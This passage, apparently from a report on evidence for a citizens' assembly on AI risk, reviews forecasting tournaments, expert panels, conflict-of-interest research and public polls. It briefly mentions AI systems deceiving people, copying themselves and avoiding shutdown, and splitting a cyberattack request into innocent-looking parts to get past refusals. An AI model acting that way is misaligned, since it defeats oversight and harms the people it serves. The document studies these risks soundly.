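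Most of these experiments gave people minutes to answer trivia questions, while assembly members have days or weeks and can question witnesses. The extra time could help them find errors, but it also gives a dominant speaker longer to influence the group. Forecasting tournaments on AI come closer to an assembly's task, since participants have time to study the subject and argue about it.

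## Structured debates about AI risk: tournaments, expert panels and an audience study

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants had those four months to study their questions and argue about them. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats. The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other and move closer to agreement.

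An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards people whose predictions come true. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained that this works badly for human extinction because feedback comes slowly and good near-term proxies are hard to find. The organisers therefore offered money for accuracy only on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For risks up to 2100, they asked participants for their own estimates without payment, and rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Participants could also win cash if their teammates voted their explanations the most useful.

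Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first gave private forecasts with written reasons. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

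In the tournament, extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. In the private first stage, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

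Even this convergence may reflect dropout rather than changed minds. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Suppose five experts say 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, for a median of 6%. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls to 3% although nobody has changed their forecast. Karger doubts that dropout distorted the final figures much, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts, but he considers it a big problem for measuring changes during the tournament.

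The two groups did agree about some risks. Both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. In his review of the results on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as with global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened. The experts were therefore not more pessimistic about every risk, and both groups could use data when it was available.

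Estimates for unprecedented events may be easy to shift, though. The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public online, whose median estimate for human extinction from AI was 2%, between the experts' figure and the superforecasters'. They then showed the same people the probabilities of various rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up with the rarest events removed from the list, several people just picked the lowest number offered. If an assembly reported a 2% chance of extinction, that figure might therefore reflect little more than how its organisers asked the question. When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tried the same test on the experts or superforecasters.

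### Why so few people changed their minds

The format was probably part of the problem. Participants typed comments on an online platform, and some later said that replies took more than a week, or that they knew their teammates only as usernames. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, as saying that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and he failed to persuade superforecasters who suspected that recent progress was hype. In one exchange Karger recalls, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they made no further progress.

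Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. People can do this more easily when events can't prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The pattern of forecasts also fits another explanation, because someone who sincerely expects AI progress to accelerate sharply would make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for the end of the century.

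The debate also took place before the release of ChatGPT, which may explain some of the superforecasters' doubts about AI. But when the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

### Scoring the forecasts that came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four were about how well AI would do on tests of ability, and it did better than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

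| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

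Superforecasters were less worried about AI than experts were, and had also been more wrong about how fast it would improve. This is not enough to conclude that the experts were closer to the truth about the danger. In climate technology, where experts were again more optimistic about progress, they did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the real price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

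Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or trends that moved slowly, which suited both rules.

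Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. Participants don't have to agree for this to work, so a mini-public could get a similar benefit by recording each member's estimate and taking the median. An assembly that spends its last day negotiating a single figure might lose some of that benefit.

Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk. The results so far therefore give an assembly no basis for using forecasters' track records to decide whom to believe about extinction.

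Even knowing the outcome in 2100 would do little to settle which estimate was right, as Alexander points out. Suppose someone initially thinks 3% and 0.38% are equally likely to be the right estimate, and humanity survives the century. The probability of survival was 97% under the first estimate and 99.62% under the second, so she should now put the chance that 3% was right at 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.9962), or about 49%, down from 50%.

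### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

Some critics thought that tournament participants hadn't engaged deeply enough with any one subject. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller, eight-week project with 22 participants in April and May 2023, and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree.

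Eleven participants were sceptics who had given very low forecasts of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped to find them, as did other people in effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a grave danger. In the earlier tournament, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said that they had attended an effective altruism meetup.

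Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

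Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute had hoped to trace the gap to different expectations about the next few years, which events could then settle. So participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

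One reason the figure is so small is that a consistent forecaster's estimate already takes the possible answers into account. The institute gives the example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks that some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

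She would change her mind dramatically only if something she considers unlikely happened. The sceptics were in a similar position on the METR question. According to Karger, they gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would presumably become more worried too, so the finding could reduce the ratio between the two groups' forecasts while widening the gap in percentage points. But participants considered only one event at a time, and several surprises together might move them much more. They may also be poor judges of how they would react.

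The two sides were much closer on the next thousand years. The median estimate of the chance that AI would do severe harm in that time was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Severe harm included causing extinction, halving the population or making most people's lives miserable. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

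The institute concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. That is plausible, but the thousand-year question changed both the period and the kinds of harm, and nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The institute also found a difference in general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought about how humans had wiped out many less intelligent species, and they were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

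The choice of participants probably made agreement harder to reach. The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly, and they are likely to be more attached to their views than the average well-informed person. If different people had recommended the participants, the concerned group's initial estimate might also have been well below 25%. The project is therefore good evidence that intelligent opponents can understand each other and still disagree, but poor evidence of how far experts in general disagree.

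Several sceptics did not find their own low forecasts reassuring. One said a 1% risk was high, and another thought a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Karger wonders whether people who can't agree on the probabilities might agree on what to do. An assembly that put the cost of restricting AI at 0.05% of the loss averted would favour a restriction whichever group's final forecast it used. If it put the cost at 1%, it would need to know which group was right.

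### Ranking the risks

A Delphi study reduces personal rivalry in debate by having experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how severe 24 kinds of AI risk would be over the following five years, each rating the risks they knew about.

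The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or spread copies of itself, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, the averages fell for every risk, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

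These figures are not comparable with the tournament's. In the Delphi study, an event could count as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. In the tournament, it had to kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The brief description of "pragmatic" precautions also left each expert to imagine a different set of policies.

The experts agreed more about who should act than about which danger mattered most. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. By this standard, the panel mostly agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible for dealing with the risks, and it gave governments and regulators similar ratings. The panel rated members of the public among the most vulnerable. It reached consensus on 81% of the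 ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". When each expert chose three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

Saeri and colleagues report that Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis. They add that some panellists may have worked for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, and argue that anonymous answers and averaging limit the effect. These measures should stop one prominent employee of a developer from swaying the rest. But if many panellists had a similar stake, averaging would not remove their shared bias, and anonymity would make it harder for readers to detect. The panel did assign heavy responsibility to developers, which one would not expect if it were biased in the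 industry's favour.

### Newcomers at a public talk

Most people in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration had firm views and kept them. People new to the subject may be much easier to persuade, as Kestin and Soares (2026) found in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes and argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then discussed the argument with him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

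About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching questionnaires before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one range.

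Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups arrived with similar views, so most of the difference between them arose during the event. Ten experts are too few to draw conclusions about experts in general, but across the whole audience, the upward shift shrank fairly steadily as familiarity increased.

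The study had no control group. Outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds in about an hour, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and knew what he hoped they would say. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but the students in Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich experiment also became more confident without their groups becoming significantly more accurate.

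Soares is also an interested expert, since his book and his institute both benefit when audiences take his warnings seriously, and he co-wrote the study of his own talk. Kestin's objections gave the audience some balance, but the audience didn't hear from an opponent with equal time and an equally well-rehearsed case. A stronger experiment would randomly assign half of the newcomers to hear a sceptic first. If each half moved towards the view of the speaker it heard first, and the difference persisted after everyone had heard both, the order of speakers would be affecting the result.

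A representative assembly would contain many more newcomers than the tournament did. Its members would probably change their minds more than the experts and superforecasters, and would depend more on whoever chose the witnesses. The Harvard results don't show how far or in which direction they would move, because people who attend an evening talk with that title are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The other studies recruited people for their forecasting skill or expertise, or because they held opposing views. The tournament's organisers did survey members of the public, but those people answered on their own and took no part in the debate.

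Researchers could recruit a representative group by lottery and ask them to forecast AI progress over the next year or two, the kind of question the tournament has already scored. A random half would then hear evidence and discuss it before everyone forecast again. The gap in accuracy between the tournament's participants and its public sample gives a rough idea of how much the public could improve. If the half that deliberated closed much of that gap and the other half didn't, that would be direct evidence that learning and discussion make ordinary people better at predicting AI.

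## Experiments and professional records: advice given under a conflict of interest

An assembly on AI risk would take much of its evidence from people with a stake in its conclusions, and the usual safeguard is to make them declare their interest. American regulators and broadcasters adopted this safeguard for stock analysts in the early 2000s. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares a "buy" or "strong buy". Many worked for banks that wanted business from the companies they rated. In several experiments, however, declaring an interest left listeners worse off.

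### Coins in a jar

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, divided 147 students into estimators and advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, while advisers could examine it closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

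Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. In half of these conflicted groups, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money. Advisers also made a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see how far they exaggerated. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the averages:

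| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

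Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by another $4, but estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, so their errors grew and their earnings fell.

Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. Others may have felt morally free to mislead estimators who had been warned. Estimators probably found it hard to ignore a number once they had seen it. In a related experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after suggesting either 422 million or 141 million. Warning students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer did not significantly change how much it influenced their estimates.

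The jars were a flawed test because students generally underestimated their value, so inflated advice sometimes moved guesses closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost the same as the true average of $18.16, although individual guesses were further out. A second experiment, with 261 people and the prices of real houses, largely removed this problem. Each estimator also kept the same adviser for four houses, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand.

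Disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest left the estimators they advised worse off. Conflicted advisers exaggerated house values relative to their private estimates by about $31,000 without disclosure and $52,000 with it. Estimators discounted the advice by $11,000 and $26,000 respectively, but the larger discount didn't offset the added exaggeration. They earned $1.37 a house without disclosure and $0.87 with it.

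Robertson, in *Biased Advice*, repeated and extended the coin experiment, and warns that compulsory disclosure can hurt laypeople by making the advice worse. It is less certain that disclosure does this by easing advisers' consciences. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, which pools many experiments on moral licence, reports signs of publication bias that probably inflate the effect. But it matters little to an assembly whether a witness exaggerates for this reason or out of calculation.

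### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

A listener may also follow advice she doesn't believe. In six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could reduce people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they felt to follow it. Once an adviser has said that she earns a bonus if you agree, refusing can feel like denying her a favour. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by the same three researchers, reports that people also worry about seeming to accuse the adviser of bias. This worry persisted whether the conflict was large or small, but it diminished when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.

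Organisers of an assembly could therefore announce each witness's interests themselves, and let members record their views privately after the witness has left. They should also expect some members to treat a declaration of interest as a credential, since a statement such as "I helped to build this model" is both. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger's disclosure could increase readers' trust in the blogger's expertise, and so make the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers deliberated on the disclosure, which assembly members should be more likely to do than someone skimming a web page.

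Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (*Nothing to Declare*, 2014) told advisers how many dots were filled in a grid of 900. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate how many were filled. When advisers had no choice about their conflict, 67% gave biased advice with disclosure and 33% without it. In the next experiment, advisers chose between a reward for accuracy and a possibly larger one for a high estimate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict, but only 33% did when they knew they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of advisees who got within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%.

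Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable experiments carry over to real life, because many of them make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. This objection applies less to Sah and Loewenstein's result, which came mainly from advisers turning down the conflict. But evidence from medicine is mixed too. According to research cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of branded and generic drugs. A 2012 federal law had little effect on companies' average payments to prescribers, but led them to pay more to fewer doctors.

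An academic who knows she may have to declare a developer's consulting fee can refuse it, but a developer's employee can't refuse her salary without leaving her job. Disclosure is therefore likely to do more to keep outside experts independent than to make a company's own staff more candid.

### The same files, scored for different sides

Advisers in these experiments knew the answer, or had a good idea of it, and chose to overstate it. Experts on AI often interpret ambiguous evidence, and may favour their employer without noticing. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues, tested professionals for this kind of bias.

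*Bias in the Court*, an article in Pacific Standard, describes an experiment in which researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders, in return for paid work a few weeks later. When 108 of them came back, a lawyer spoke to each for about 15 minutes. Half were told that the lawyer represented the prosecution, and the rest that the lawyer represented the defence. The experts then scored what they believed were files from a large legal case, for $100 a file. Everyone had the same three main files, and only four people guessed that the case was a sham.

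On a checklist for psychopathy, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In 29% of all possible pairs of one prosecution expert and one defence expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The usual threshold for concern is a score of 30, so a six-point difference can move an offender across it. The largest difference between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect given that the experts had only a short talk and were paid a few hundred dollars.

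Not every expert was biased. When the researchers later sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, the participants tended to name people unlike themselves. Public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

Random assignment matters here because lawyers usually choose experts who already agree with them, and experts choose their clients. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists for *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased Before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* and found that their attitudes to capital punishment influenced which side they would work for in capital cases. Selection and the influence of the job probably both operate at AI companies. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is less likely to join a developer, and someone who joins may become less worried about it.

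Later attempts to reproduce the drift have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Ratings of the allegation's credibility didn't differ significantly between participants working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. However, those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. Using a structured method to compare rival explanations made no significant difference.

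An assembly could therefore get a misleading selection of evidence from a witness whose overall conclusion looks moderate. Murrie's team found a smaller bias on their second tool, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. That is a reason to ask AI testers to set their rules for doubtful cases before they see any results. Robertson recommends that experts not know which side wants their opinion, and this should sometimes be possible with AI. A tester can score records of a model's behaviour without knowing whose model it is, provided the records don't reveal this.

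### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, but it makes the final decision itself. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011.

Members with a financial interest only in the drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If members without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, these members would have a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board solely for the sponsor had 4.97 times the odds, or a chance of about 83% on the same assumption. Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from those with no ties.

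Owning a financial stake is the conflict of interest closest to that in AI, where developers often pay staff partly in shares. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* reports that committee members who owned a stake only in the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour. At a later conference, covered in AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*, Kanter said that serving on a sponsor's advisory committee or holding a financial stake in the sponsor raised the likelihood of a favourable vote "from 50% to 85%".

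These are correlations, and companies may invite experts onto their boards because those experts already like the drug. Other studies have found weaker links. The campaign group Public Citizen studied 221 meetings and found only a weak relationship between conflicts and votes. It concluded, as the trade publication Pink Sheet reported, that excluding conflicted members would not have changed any outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak positive link on the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts and a negative one on a broader measure. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted votes better. The strong effect thus seems limited to a few close, exclusive ties, and studies that combine these with looser ties may miss it.

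Pham-Kanter measured how people voted, and a board member who knows the drug well might be right to vote for the sponsor. Her results are evidence of a lean toward the sponsor, but they can't show how many bad drugs were approved because of it.

By analogy, an expert who has worked for several AI developers might be fairly neutral about which of their models is safest, but not about a law that would cost all of them money.

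### Trials that manufacturers pay for

Sponsorship may also affect the research that a committee reads. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60 in 100 other studies had favourable results, about 76 in 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

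Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. Companies might pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. That could explain better results, but not why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83, based on six papers).

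Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of its question, its design, selective reporting and spin. An AI developer could carefully test whether its model refuses a direct request for help with a cyberattack, but never test whether it refuses the same request split into 20 innocent-looking parts. An assembly that checked only how well the company ran the first test would miss this omission.

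### Witnesses or judges

Drug committee members generally have other jobs, so their votes are only a rough guide to how an AI developer's staff would behave. An engineer with $2 million in her employer's shares would lose $200,000 if a new rule cut the share price by a tenth. The forensic experts, by contrast, gained nothing if their side won. The GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a member the FDA allowed to take part despite owning shares in two affected companies. The shares were worth between $25,000 and $50,000, less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. Many AI engineers have too much invested in their employers to qualify under a similar test.

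Excluding experts who have a conflict of interest would lose a lot of knowledge. The Searle Civil Justice Institute reports that commentators inside and outside the FDA have worried about losing expertise on drugs in the same way. So far the loss there looks manageable, since conflicts kept members of the FDA's two opioid committees out 15 times in 496 invitations. The proportion would be far higher in AI, because most people who have worked on unreleased models work for the developers.

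The better solution is to let interested experts give evidence but not vote. Suppose each member of an 11-person committee has a 50% chance of voting for approval. If three of them join the sponsor's advisory board and their chance rises to 83%, as in Pham-Kanter's figures, the chance of a majority for approval rises from 50% to 74%, assuming members vote independently. Those three could tell the committee everything they know as witnesses, and opponents could question them in public. Letting them vote as well would add their bias to the decision without adding any information.

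The FDA already requires a formal waiver for a voting committee member with a financial conflict, but lets a guest speaker present after declaring the conflict. Some committees also had non-voting company representatives, although in April 2025 the agency announced that it would remove them where the law allowed.

This arrangement doesn't make the evidence neutral. The coin-jar advisers had no vote either, and they still moved the estimators' guesses. Interested witnesses can also crowd out other witnesses. *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, from Mass General Brigham, reports that 43% of public speakers at 161 drug committee meetings declared a conflict of interest. An assembly would need to limit how many witnesses come from developers and pay independent specialists to check those witnesses' claims.

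People without a stake may also know too little to judge. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy 3D Communications, *FDA's Use of Advisory Committees*, one committee member complained of being one of the only voters with clinical expertise in the subject. Another respondent wanted non-specialists to keep their votes because they had no "skin in the game". Both have a point, so independent specialists could sit with an AI assembly throughout and explain the evidence without voting, and members could ask the developer's staff to answer the specialists' doubts.

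The rule should cover intellectual as well as financial conflicts of interest. In December 2025, an interviewee in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* said that officials had cancelled nearly all the committee meetings and instead convened ad hoc panels with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest. A campaigner who has staked her career on AI being catastrophic should testify without a vote, for the same reason that a developer's engineer should.

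Ordinary members may have interests too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take drug companies' money. Many people chosen by lottery will own a few technology shares through a pension, so a ban on every tie would exclude much of the public. Organisers would instead have to publish a threshold before the draw. Setting such rules has been difficult even for the FDA, which withdrew its guidance on members' financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it when the GAO reported in March 2026.

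## Surveys: what the public, experts and AI company staff believe

A lottery for an assembly on AI would mostly pick people who are already uneasy about the technology. In a poll published by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with only about half of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same overall share, 63%, from a February survey. Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, while only 19% called the pace about right. The "too fast" share therefore seems fairly reliable, but some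 of the people who appear content with the pace may have no opinion about it.

Public concern about AI has grown since Pew began asking about it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys with different wordings, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

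### Extinction

Within about a month in autumn 2026, three pollsters asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity, and the headline figures ranged from 33% to 73%. The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults in late September, in which 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Earlier that month, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online to grade the risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about several dangers, and 33% said there was a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

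The same person could contribute to all three results. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well be very concerned about it, call the risk moderate, and still not call it high. Roser takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair but leaves open how large they think it is. Asking people for a number doesn't reliably solve this, as the public's unstable estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

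People also worry more about other effects of AI than about extinction. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Job losses worried 64% of them and losing the ability to think for themselves worried 56%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. If organisers limited an assembly to extinction, many members' main worry would not be on the agenda.

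### Voters and AI researchers

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked the same questions of 396 registered American voters and 118 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Both groups rated 18 possible harms over "the next decade or two", from loss of privacy to extinction. They used one slider to rate each harm's likelihood from 0% to 100% and another to rate its impact from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

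Voters rated the harms as both more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. But they broadly agreed on how the harms compared, with both groups rating disasters such as the collapse of civilisation as much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much worse if they happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say which group was more accurate. The researchers might have played down risks that their own work creates, or voters might have overrated vivid dangers such as terrorism.

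The samples are a weakness. The team emailed 8,000 researchers and only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part, so unusually worried or unusually relaxed people could easily be over-represented. The 396 voters came from an online recruitment platform, and the team had to weight their answers heavily to match the electorate. The weighted results are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 140 voters.

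Other surveys of researchers find a wide spread of opinion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey of conference authors, much larger than its own, in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. In Field's own sample of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both. An assembly told that "most experts are concerned" would learn very little about how large they think the danger is.

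### Trust in companies, governments and independent experts

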